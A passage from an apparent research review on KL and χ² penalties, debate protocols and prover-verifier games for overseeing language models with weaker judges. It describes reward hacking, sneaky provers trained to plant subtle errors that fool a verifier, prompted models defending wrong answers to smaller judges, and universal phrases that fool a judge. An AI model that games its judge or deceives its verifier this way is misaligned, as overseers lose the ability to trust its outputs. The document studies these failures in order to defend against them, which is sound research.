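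These fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they support the rule for K only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues also trained only proxies, not a policy. Their bound levels off but never falls, because their theory defines the proxy's score for a response as its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing such a score too hard wastes KL but doesn't lower quality. Quality falls only if the proxy's scores are systematically too high for some responses, as the judge's are for the trick in the first example.

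### A judge that nobody trained on comparisons

In debate, the judge may be a person or a language model with frozen weights, so there is no M to put into the formula. The limit from K still applies, because its proof doesn't depend on the judge. For a yes-or-no measure of quality, such as whether the final answer is correct, the same inequality holds with σ = ½, whatever the distribution. Accuracy can then rise or fall by at most √(K/2). If K is at most 0.02 nats, even the worst judge can't change accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so it no longer constrains accuracy.

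A trainer has to replace the limit from M with a measurement. Bakshi and Bose did this for their fixed scorers by ranking 100 pairs of candidate plans and using the scorer's errors on those pairs to set the strength of the search. In two of their tasks, this kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return and was the safest method they tried. But this method can't detect an error that the scorer shares with whoever ranks the pairs. In debate, a trainer could compare the judge's votes with known answers, provided the test questions resemble the ones that nobody can check. Averaging more votes from the same judge reduces its random errors but not the errors it makes every time.

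The counting argument applies more directly to a trained verifier. If the verifier is trained on M solutions labelled correct or incorrect, its training data contains at most M responses instead of 2M, and the ceiling becomes ln(1 + pM) nats.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argue that for some errors in the judge's scores, no setting of the KL penalty is an adequate guard. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

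The policy almost always copies the reference policy but rarely produces a response with an enormous score. Suppose a score above t has probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. To add about 10 to the average score, the policy must produce such responses with probability 10/t.

| Threshold t | Probability of a score above t | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | KL if the tail is exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
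| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL needed keeps falling as responses become rarer and more extreme, while with the exponential tail it stays near 10 nats. For heavy-tailed scores, the sum Z that normalizes the target distribution is infinite, so the penalized objective has no maximum at any β. "Catastrophic" here means that the policy gets an arbitrarily high score with no improvement in true quality, not that it is necessarily worse than the reference policy.

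Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light tails. An automated search for high-scoring inputs to the larger model raised the score from 0.33 to 2.24, but only with text whose log-probability was about −1,340. Producing that text 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and add about 0.02 to the average score.

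The usual reply is to bound the reward, for example by using a share of votes, and Kwa and colleagues accept that this prevents the failure. The reward needs only an upper bound, so the logarithm of an acceptance probability, which has no lower limit but never exceeds zero, is also safe in this respect.

Bounding rewards is a problem when extreme outcomes are real. If a trading system's rewards are clipped, training may not penalize a ruinous loss more than a moderate one. Similarly, a debate verdict between 0 and 1 gives a debater no extra reward for exposing a disastrous error instead of a trivial one. A bound also doesn't make the judge's scores correct. All the scores in this section's first example lie between 0 and 1, and the trick still dominates at small β. Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues' curves fall for a similar reason. Even light-tailed errors can give the highest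 scores to poor responses if the errors depend on quality.

### A reference policy that only imitates people

Cohen and colleagues object that the penalty measures distance from a model of people, not from people themselves. This objection applies even when rewards are bounded. Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. A policy identical to the model then has zero KL divergence from the model and infinite KL divergence from people. A model can predict people well, and so have a small KL(people ‖ model), while still giving some probability to actions they never take.

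The proof of their theorem shows how a policy can exploit this. An ideal Bayesian predictor considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its description. For any hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event first occurs and then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. Both fit the data from before the event equally well, so if the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy can therefore switch to maximizing reward after the event with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

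In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the teacher that learned to say nothing, GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcripts in 85% of comparisons against the policy with a 10-nat KL budget, and in 89% against the policy with a 20-nat budget. They still consider KL better than some alternatives, such as a cap on total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event. That cap would shift probability only towards actions that maximize the flawed reward, even with a perfect model of people.

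One reply is that real models aren't ideal Bayesian predictors. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their experiment confirms only part of the argument. Another is that tight budgets can still work under the theorem. With verdicts between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a switch that takes 14 nats incurs a penalty of 1.4, which exceeds the highest possible verdict. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.7, and the switch can be worthwhile if ordinary arguments usually lose. A critic may also point out the odd behaviour to the judge, which nobody did when the teacher was silent.

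Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead. Their cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, a policy that stays within K nats of this imitator also stays within K nats of the people it imitates. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and a policy held this close to human behaviour might not become much more capable than people.

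### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

Some researchers keep the reference policy but replace KL with another divergence, such as χ² (chi-squared). The χ² divergence is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over responses sampled from the reference policy π₀, so it rises much faster than KL when a policy makes a rare response common. In the heavy-tailed example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the KL from 0.15 to 0.02 nats but raises χ² from about 100,000 to about a million.

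There is also a direct link between χ² and the judge's errors. Suppose these errors have standard deviation σₑ on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the judged gain of any policy then differs from its true gain by at most

σₑ · √χ²

Bakshi and Bose show that no smaller bound holds if we know only the size of the errors. If the errors' tails are also no heavier than a normal distribution's, the argument that gave the limit from K also gives a bound of σₑ · √(2 · KL). A KL penalty therefore relies on an assumption about the judge's rarest errors that a χ² penalty doesn't need.

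With a penalty of (β/2) · χ², the best policy multiplies each response's probability by

max( 0, (r(y) − c) / β )

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is at most 1 + 1/β, so at β = 0.1 no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, compared with up to 22,000 times under a KL penalty. In the first example, the trick takes 98% of the KL target at β = 0.02, but only about 1% of the χ² target. The same β isn't equally strict in the two penalties, so it is fairer to compare the range of settings that work. Sound arguments make up at least 90% of the KL target for β between about 0.05 and 0.3, and of the χ² target for β between about 0.002 and 0.38.

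Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a χ² term to a direct alignment method and prove that the trained policy does almost as well as any policy that the preference data cover well. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In one of their examples, an excellent response and a worthless one each have probability 1/(2n), so the comparisons may easily contain neither. The fitted reward can then be high for the worthless response and low for the excellent one. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL target gives the worthless response 96% of the probability, while a χ² penalty keeps it to about 1% at most.

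Their guarantee assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, that rewards are bounded, and that each response has a single score that determines people's choices. They prove that no method can match this guarantee when preferences can be cyclic and the aim is therefore an equilibrium between two policies. A version trained by self-play has a weaker guarantee, which requires the data to cover more policies, so a χ² penalty doesn't give the same assurance for two players who train against each other.

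Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, and ending up with less true reward than that policy had. They prove a lower bound on how much χ²-penalized training improves the true reward, and the penalty it requires becomes weaker as the correlation rises. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the coefficient as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. For a judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the coefficient is 0.24 at a correlation of 0.6 and 0.13 at 0.9. In RLHF and in simulations of traffic, epidemic control and blood-sugar control, Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² was less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient and often produced more true reward.

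But χ² makes all rare responses harder to reach, including good ones. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million critique can rise to at most 11 in a million, compared with about 2% under a KL penalty. So a χ² penalty suits a reference policy that already argues well and a judge with unknown weaknesses, but is a poor choice if the debaters still have to discover the decisive arguments.

### Faults that the penalty preserves

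A tight penalty of either kind protects against errors in responses that are rare under the reference policy, if ordinary good responses earn nearly as much, but it does little about errors in common responses. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers flatter the reader, and the judge scores flattering answers 0.9 and equally good plain ones 0.8. At β = 0.1, 54% of the KL target's answers are flattering. At β = 1, 32% still are. Getting below 30% requires a better judge or a different reference policy, because raising β further only moves the share closer to 30%.

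The penalty also preserves weaknesses that the judge would correct. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *GARDO* that a uniform KL penalty slowed learning in image generators because it held the model to a mediocre starting point. They instead penalized only the images that the main reward model rated much higher than two other reward models did. Penalizing about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking, and the model could improve freely on the rest. The method depends on the reward models making different mistakes. Judges built from the same language model may all overrate the same argument, and a debater that used it would then escape the penalty.

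## Rehearse the protocol with best-of-n sampling

A debater trained against a fallible judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Best-of-n sampling can reveal the more common errors without any training, because it selects the starting model's winning arguments, much as early training would make them more likely.

Trainers can also test a debate protocol in other ways without changing a model's weights. The method that needs the least compute is to run each debate once and check whether the judge's score correlates with correctness. This shows whether the first updates would push toward correct answers, but a correlation that is almost perfect at the start can still turn negative later. Sampling many responses and selecting among them shows the effects of further optimization, though only among responses that the model already produces. A trainer can also keep rewriting the prompt, or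 show a debater its past verdicts and ask it to do better. This may find strategies that sampling would miss, but reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily find the same ones.

### Selection as conditioning

Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. If ties are rare, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by

n · uⁿ⁻¹

because any of the n draws can be the response, and the other n − 1 must all score lower. This is the target distribution for the reward ln u with β = 1/(n − 1). It is also a Bayesian update on the event that the response beats n − 1 rivals. For n = 10, β is about 0.11 and the KL divergence is about 1.4 nats.

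Best-of-n depends only on how the responses rank, while KL-penalized training depends on how far apart their scores are. If every solution scores between 0.90 and 0.91, best-of-10 still makes the top one about ten times as likely as before. Training on the scores with β = 0.1 would multiply its odds relative to the bottom one by only 1.1. A trainer who has already chosen a β can reweight the same samples by exp(r/β) instead of keeping only the best one.

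### Selecting for persuasion

Early experiments used best-of-n sampling to make debaters more persuasive, then measured the judge's accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters a story that the judge couldn't read and assigned them opposing answers to a question about it. Another model chose the most persuasive of up to 16 candidate arguments. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasion made the judge less accurate in consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer. With best-of-16, language-model judges reached 76% accuracy in debate and 54% in consultancy.

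The judge could learn about the story only through the debaters, so debate may have helped by bringing out evidence rather than by exposing bad reasoning. The earlier paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that stronger debaters made judges only marginally more accurate. On tasks without a hidden text, the debaters hardly differed.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own positions and selected the best of four speeches. On ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, selection raised a GPT-5-nano judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% with a critic but lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% without one. On coding tasks, selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate. The proposed answers stayed fixed throughout, so the experiments couldn't show whether training on the verdicts would produce better answers.

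### A tree of 50,000 debates

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, 2026) selects among the answers too. It measures proposer accuracy, the probability that the selected solution is correct, which can rise even if the judge's verdicts get no more accurate. For example, a judge that scores every solution too low may still rank them correctly.

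For each question, the full procedure is as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions.
2. For each solution, it writes 50 critiques. The prompt forbids it to concede that the solution is correct.
3. For each critique, it writes 20 rebuttals.
4. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each transcript and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
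5. Best-of-n selection among the rebuttals to a critique favours high scores. The average score after selection becomes the critique's value.
6. Selection among the critiques of a solution favours low values, since the critic wants the proposer to lose. The average after selection becomes the solution's value.
7. Selection among the solutions favours high values.

The selection steps need no new samples. If a response ranks k-th from the bottom in a pool of N, best-of-n selects it with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ. At n = 10, the top solution of 50 is selected 18% of the time, and one of the top five is selected 65% of the time. A single tree therefore gives results for many values of n, and a trainer can raise n for the critic while keeping it fixed for the proposer.

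For each question, the tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost about $500, plus $3 for judging. Rebuttals account for 50,000 of those calls, so leaving them out would cut the cost to perhaps a twentieth. The debaters had no hidden reasoning, to save money. Critics therefore often raised and withdrew several false objections before they found a real one, which could make the judge suspicious of the real objection.

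### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

Gould and colleagues tested 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts. Ten came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The others were ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and theorems from miniF2F, which the proposer had to prove in Lean.

On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy, so ten or twenty samples were enough to exploit the judge. On ARC-AGI-1, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding an unoptimized critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both LiveCodeBench and miniF2F. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on miniF2F it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate.

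Extra rounds also add text, so Gould and colleagues gave lone proposers a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking helped more than debate on miniF2F. The general pattern held for other debaters and judges, and for 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time.

### Why a stronger critic made no difference

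Selecting the harshest critiques instead of ordinary ones had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Gould and colleagues computed 95% intervals by resampling the questions, solutions and critiques, and they consider the result inconclusive. Ten questions are too few to detect a small effect. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over ten questions has a standard error of about 6 points, which would hide a true gain of 5 points.

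The method itself may also understate how much a better critic helps. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 after four critiques. A wrong one scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 after three critiques that miss its error, and 0 after the one that finds it.

| | Judge alone | Ordinary critic | Best-of-4 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

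The correct solution scores higher with either critic, so best-of-n selects it both times. But the optimized critic widens the reward gap, and the size of that gap matters in a KL-penalized run. At β = 0.1, the ordinary critic multiplies the odds of the correct solution over the wrong one by 1.6, and the optimized critic multiplies them by about 44. Reweighting the tree by exp(r/β) would show this difference.

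The ordinary critic's score is also an average over 50 critiques, which removes much of the noise in the judge's verdict. A follow-up to the study found that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while selecting harsher ones helped little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* (2026) found something similar with images. An agent names the class of an image and reveals 4 of its 36 cells to a small frozen classifier, the judge. Quantilizers control how hard the agent optimizes. When a lone agent went from random choice to full optimization, its answers became 3.1 to 22.8 points less accurate across six datasets. When an opponent chose half the cells, the change in accuracy ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain. But debate never beat the average of the judge's verdicts over random cells by more than 2.9 points.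 The opponent mostly kept the agent from showing the judge rare, misleading views of the image.

Individual transcripts from Gould and colleagues show that optimizing the critic raised accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions because stronger critiques more often worked out a numerical counterexample. Optimizing the critic lowered accuracy on another question, where even the best critiques failed to find a counterexample.

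One of the problems asks how many steps, on average, a random walk from the centre of a tree with N arms of length M takes to visit every vertex. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which fits the one sample case. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also got 6 for that case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique got 4, and the judge's score dropped to zero.

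The true value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and reaching the other takes 4 more steps on average. So the formula is wrong, but the critique that convinced the judge also contained a miscalculation. A judge that answers in a single token can hardly check this calculation, and a critic trained on its verdicts might learn to make up the number. When Gould and colleagues let the judge reason before answering on LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose for proposers without a critic but otherwise barely changed.

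### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong debaters with weaker judges from the same model families to find a way to predict whether a critic will help. A critic helped only if it could tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge could alone, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, the gpt-oss-20B judge did its own checking in 82% without a critic and only 31% with one.

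Their first experiments found gains in three of five pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same three researchers, added mathematics and found gains in five of eight pairings. In the table, "accuracy gain" compares debate with a proposer that argues alone. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers equally.

| Task | Debater / judge | Questions | Accuracy gain in points (95% interval) | Macro-F1, debate | Macro-F1, answer only |
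|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 120 | 10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) | 0.906 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 119 | 10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) | 0.773 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 976 | 7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | 0.833 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 975 | 1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 988 | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | 0.739 | 0.729 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 738 | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | 0.690 | 0.641 |
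| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 721 | 5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | 0.746 | 0.750 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 745 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | 0.575 | 0.625 |

The gpt-oss gain in mathematics disappears if the judge sees only the answer, without the proposer's speeches. Those speeches had made the judge too willing to agree, and the critic only corrected for this. Rebuttals added little, since the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases in the pairings that gained in the first experiments.

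These critics could agree with the proposer, so a commenter objected that the setup is a scaffolded grader, not adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. They also suspect that judges often just adopt the critic's opinion. On code, the 35B Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. In zero-sum debate, the critic always disagrees, so the judge can learn only from the content of its objection. Comparing the critic's and the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers is still an easy test to run before building a tree.

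### Rare strategies and reusable tricks

Suppose one solution in 1,000 contains a phrase that always fools the judge. With best-of-10, at most 1% of the selected answers will contain it, so you probably won't see it in the rehearsal. An equally rare refutation would appear for only two or three of the 50 solutions, so selecting for it would barely change the proposer's accuracy.

Rehearsing more questions makes the phrase more likely to appear somewhere, but no more common on any one question, because selection starts afresh each time. In reinforcement learning, all the questions share one set of weights, so a win on one question can make the phrase more likely on all the others. At 512 debates per step, the phrase would appear about once every two steps at first, then increasingly often. Gould and colleagues say their method can't study such universal tricks. If a trainer already suspects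 a particular trick, prompting the model to use it raises the trick's base probability enough to test the judge against it.

### Reading a pass and a failure

The protocol passes if accuracy and win rate rise together as n grows. Passing at n = 20 shows only that the protocol works under about 2 nats of selection among responses that the model writes fairly often, so it doesn't justify a run that ends at 10 nats. The tree can also show when accuracy is about to peak, because the correlation between correctness and ln u among the selected solutions falls close to zero. This follows from the condition that Bakshi and Bose proved for lowering β, which applies here with ln u as the score.

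If accuracy falls while the win rate rises, the trainer should change the judge or the rules before training. Responses that fool the judge are common enough to appear among a few dozen samples, and reinforcement learning can move the policy much further in the same direction.

If accuracy doesn't change in the rehearsal, the result is harder to interpret. Training might still succeed, because it can build up a rare skill gradually, as Clay and colleagues showed with graded rewards, while selection works only if a sample in the pool already shows the complete skill. Gould and colleagues' view that success in the rehearsal is necessary for success in training therefore seems too strong.

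The null result for the critic may not hold in training. A prompted critic may be good enough against a proposer selected from ten samples but fail against one that has had a whole run to learn what the critic misses. Gould and colleagues suggest that optimizing the critic might start to help once the proposer exploits the prompted one. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate against a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. A trainer who froze the critic because of the rehearsal result could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

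## Train provers without losing readable proofs

A best-of-n rehearsal can't show how training changes the writing itself. Kirchner and colleagues observed such a change when they trained two provers from the same model with the same KL coefficient, one to give correct answers and the other to convince a small verifier. Only the second prover's solutions stayed readable.

### Rewarding correct answers alone

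In the correctness-only run, a program rewarded the prover based only on whether its final answer matched the answer key. The solutions grew longer as the prover solved each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still mostly right. At about 8,000 training steps the solutions reached the length limit, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People judged the initial model's solutions reliably. They were slower and made nearly twice as many errors on the trained prover's solutions, according to OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Readability fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

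The prover trained in the game reached about 60% accuracy, while the one trained only for correctness reached about 80%. OpenAI describes this as half of the possible gain, which implies that the initial model solved about 40% of the problems. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. Its size depends partly on when the correctness-only run stops. They acknowledge that an earlier checkpoint from that run would have been less accurate and more readable, but they knew of no principled way to choose one.

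### The penalty, the restart and the end of a round

Kirchner and colleagues took their KL coefficient from the default settings for ChatGPT's post-training and did not publish its value. The penalty measures distance from a model lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including proofs written by people.

Each round restarts from that model, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. By the second round, the verifier has been trained on the tricks that worked in the first, so the new sneaky prover has to find others.

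In the main run, a round ended when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. Stopping there also protected the helpful role, whose accuracy tended to fall late in a round. The two roles share one set of weights, so training the sneaky role may have damaged the helpful one. But rounds with a fixed number of steps showed broadly similar dynamics.

The reward formula also affected how easily the two roles could be told apart. One alternative gave −2 to any solution whose correctness didn't fit the role, and the verifier's score to all others. The two roles then quickly developed different styles, so a verifier could do well by recognizing the style without checking any mathematics. A very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training with this reward, whereas with the main run's reward it could do so almost perfectly at the end of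 the first round but hardly at all in the last.

### How far the soundness tests reach

The definition of soundness covers every prover in the model family, but the tests included only a limited set of attacks. Kirchner and colleagues describe these attacks as relatively close to the honest prover. They mainly wanted the verifier to catch small errors that invalidate a conclusion.

They trained new attackers whose weights were not shared with a helpful role. Two kinds used the sneaky rewards described above, and a third maximized only the verifier's score. An attacker with a sneaky reward counted as successful once 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The score-maximizing attacker counted as successful once its accuracy fell below 20%. Attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers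 were harder to exploit.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Training was unstable and produced weak provers with repetitive, garbled solutions |
| 10⁻³ | Solutions stayed readable, but two of the three kinds of attacker still found exploits until round 4 |
| 10⁻² | After round 0, no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps |
| 1 | The verifier did not become more robust, and the provers were accurate but hard to read |

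Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier that is too small may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that one as large as the prover makes mistakes the prover can more easily predict. But they tuned the mix of training data only for the 10⁻³ verifier, so poor settings might explain some of the failures.

An attacker that trains for longer, starts from another model or searches with access to the verifier's weights might still succeed. The tests also measured training in steps, not in nats of KL divergence from the initial model, so we can't tell how far a failed attacker had moved from that model. A solution here counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, even if its argument is bad.

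A verifier can have weaknesses that no attacker in a particular run exploits. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes one such verifier and suggests that the policies trained against it were too weak to find its flaws. Prompting alone can also produce successful attacks. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions before a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. It succeeded in 6% of 198 runs, and in 9% when the prompt added that the verifier was smaller and that the defence should stay convincing. These rates come from two fixed prompts and are not an upper bound on a trained attacker's success rate.

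### What people could check in 45 seconds

The main human study used solutions from the initial model, the correctness-only run, and each round's helpful prover trained with the 10⁻³ verifier. Seventy-five people made 15,983 judgments without a calculator, scratch paper, or feedback on whether they were right. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people who did no better than chance. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on, and by the end they did as well as with the initial model's solutions.

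The study excluded about a third of the problems in each round because their 128 sampled solutions were either all correct or all incorrect. This probably removes more easy problems when the prover is more accurate. People may therefore have struggled with the correctness-only prover's solutions partly because the remaining problems were harder, and not only because of how the solutions were written.

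The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. They became less accurate in later rounds, which could reflect increasingly subtle errors or fatigue. Practice should have made them more accurate. The human results for the verifier as large as the prover come from the same pilot.

Other evidence also suggests that the errors became subtler. GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions, and the average rating rose over the rounds, while the worst portion of each solution still got a very low rating. In one solution from round 3, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The prover's only mistake was writing that 1,150/400 is 3.25, which it rounded up to 4 gallons, so it charged each flatmate $100. The quotient is 2.875, so they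 need 3 gallons and owe $75 each.

### Did the prover stay close to the conditioned model?

The correctness-only run rewards readable and unreadable correct solutions equally, so exact conditioning would keep their relative odds the same as in the initial model. On a problem that the initial model solves 40% of the time, no style can be more than 2.5 times as common in the target distribution as in the initial model, whatever the value of β. If 1% of the initial model's solutions were garbled, at most 2.5% of the target's would be. The trained prover's solutions were largely garbled, so it was probably far from the target.

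The limit is looser on hard problems. If the initial model solves a problem 5% of the time, a style can become up to 20 times as common. This fits the finding that readability fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

A likely explanation is that the network can't discard wrong solutions the way exact conditioning does. It has to generate each token before the answer can be checked, and solving the problem a second way can raise the chance of a correct answer. Suppose the initial model does this in 1 of every 1,000 solutions. Always doing it adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence from the initial model. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.07, so the change increases the training objective if it raises accuracy by more than 7 percentage points. At β = 0.001, a gain of 0.7 points is enough. A small penalty can therefore fail to preserve readability even when the exact target would preserve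 it.

The experiment tests the verifier's effect fairly well. Each round had the same initial model and the same penalty, and later rounds ran longer before the sneaky role caught up. More training made solutions harder to read in the correctness-only run, but in the game they became easier to read from round to round, so the improvement must come from the verifier's changed scores and not from the prior alone.

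Other parts of the conditioning account remain interpretation:

- The role prompt can be seen as choosing a different prior. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw as a "study aid", which should make wrong solutions more likely before any training. If the frozen model reads the same prompt, as is usual, this change adds nothing to the KL penalty. Kirchner and colleagues did train a prover without roles, but they also changed its reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the prompt.
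- The restarts prevent the compounding that a moving reference policy allows, but no run carried the prover's weights forward, so nobody knows how much they contributed. They also have a price, because each new prover has to relearn whatever the last one learned about solving problems.
- The helpful prover may owe its clear style to human-written proofs. When Kirchner and colleagues repeated the game from a model without the mathematical fine-tuning, the training curves looked similar. That suggests the fine-tuning wasn't essential, but ordinary pretraining data also contains human-written proofs, and they reported no human study of this run.

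### Changing the prior before training

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, come closer to testing whether readability is inherited. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to give correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzles and exercises. They then removed the final answer from its reasoning and asked another model what answer the reasoning led to, once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two replies agreed.

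Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Tasks that scored high before training tended to score high afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.62. We would expect this from inheritance, but it could also arise because some tasks are easier to explain.

For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the starting model on worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it for correctness as before. Without the explanations, sufficiency ended below 0.1. With two or eight explanations it ended at about 0.5, and with 512 at about 0.75. Larger sets of explanations also raised final accuracy. This is good evidence that the starting distribution matters. Their list of training settings gives no KL coefficient, so the experiment doesn't show how much a KL penalty would help.

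Changing the reward also worked. When Yu and colleagues added the sufficiency score to the reward, the reasoning became easier to check and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate this score by restating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained after the researchers removed such restatements.

Training for correctness doesn't always make reasoning harder to follow. On hard competition mathematics, the same method raised sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. The model had at most 1,024 tokens for its reasoning, which may have prevented the rambling that Kirchner and colleagues saw.

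Comparisons between finished models give less direct evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning, the more accurate models tended to help less (ρ = −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh at helping weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first at helping and was also among the most accurate, so a model can do well on both. The 12 models also differ in much besides accuracy.

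*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that DeepSeek's R1, trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes, often wrote nonsense before a coherent final response, but this result has not held up well. When *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test through a different hosting provider, the share of reasoning with an illegibility score of at least 7 fell from 20% to zero, and R1 answered more questions correctly. The original author found the new evidence convincing. It is worth checking that a model is running properly before blaming its training for garbled text.

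### A separate model to write the proof

Kirchner and colleagues suggested another way to reduce the legibility tax, which is to let one model find the answer in whatever style works and train a second to explain it. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026 in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train the solver only to get correct answers, and they train a translator to play two roles. In the faithful role, the translator must explain the solver's solution without changing its answer, while in the sneaky role it must argue for a wrong answer. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

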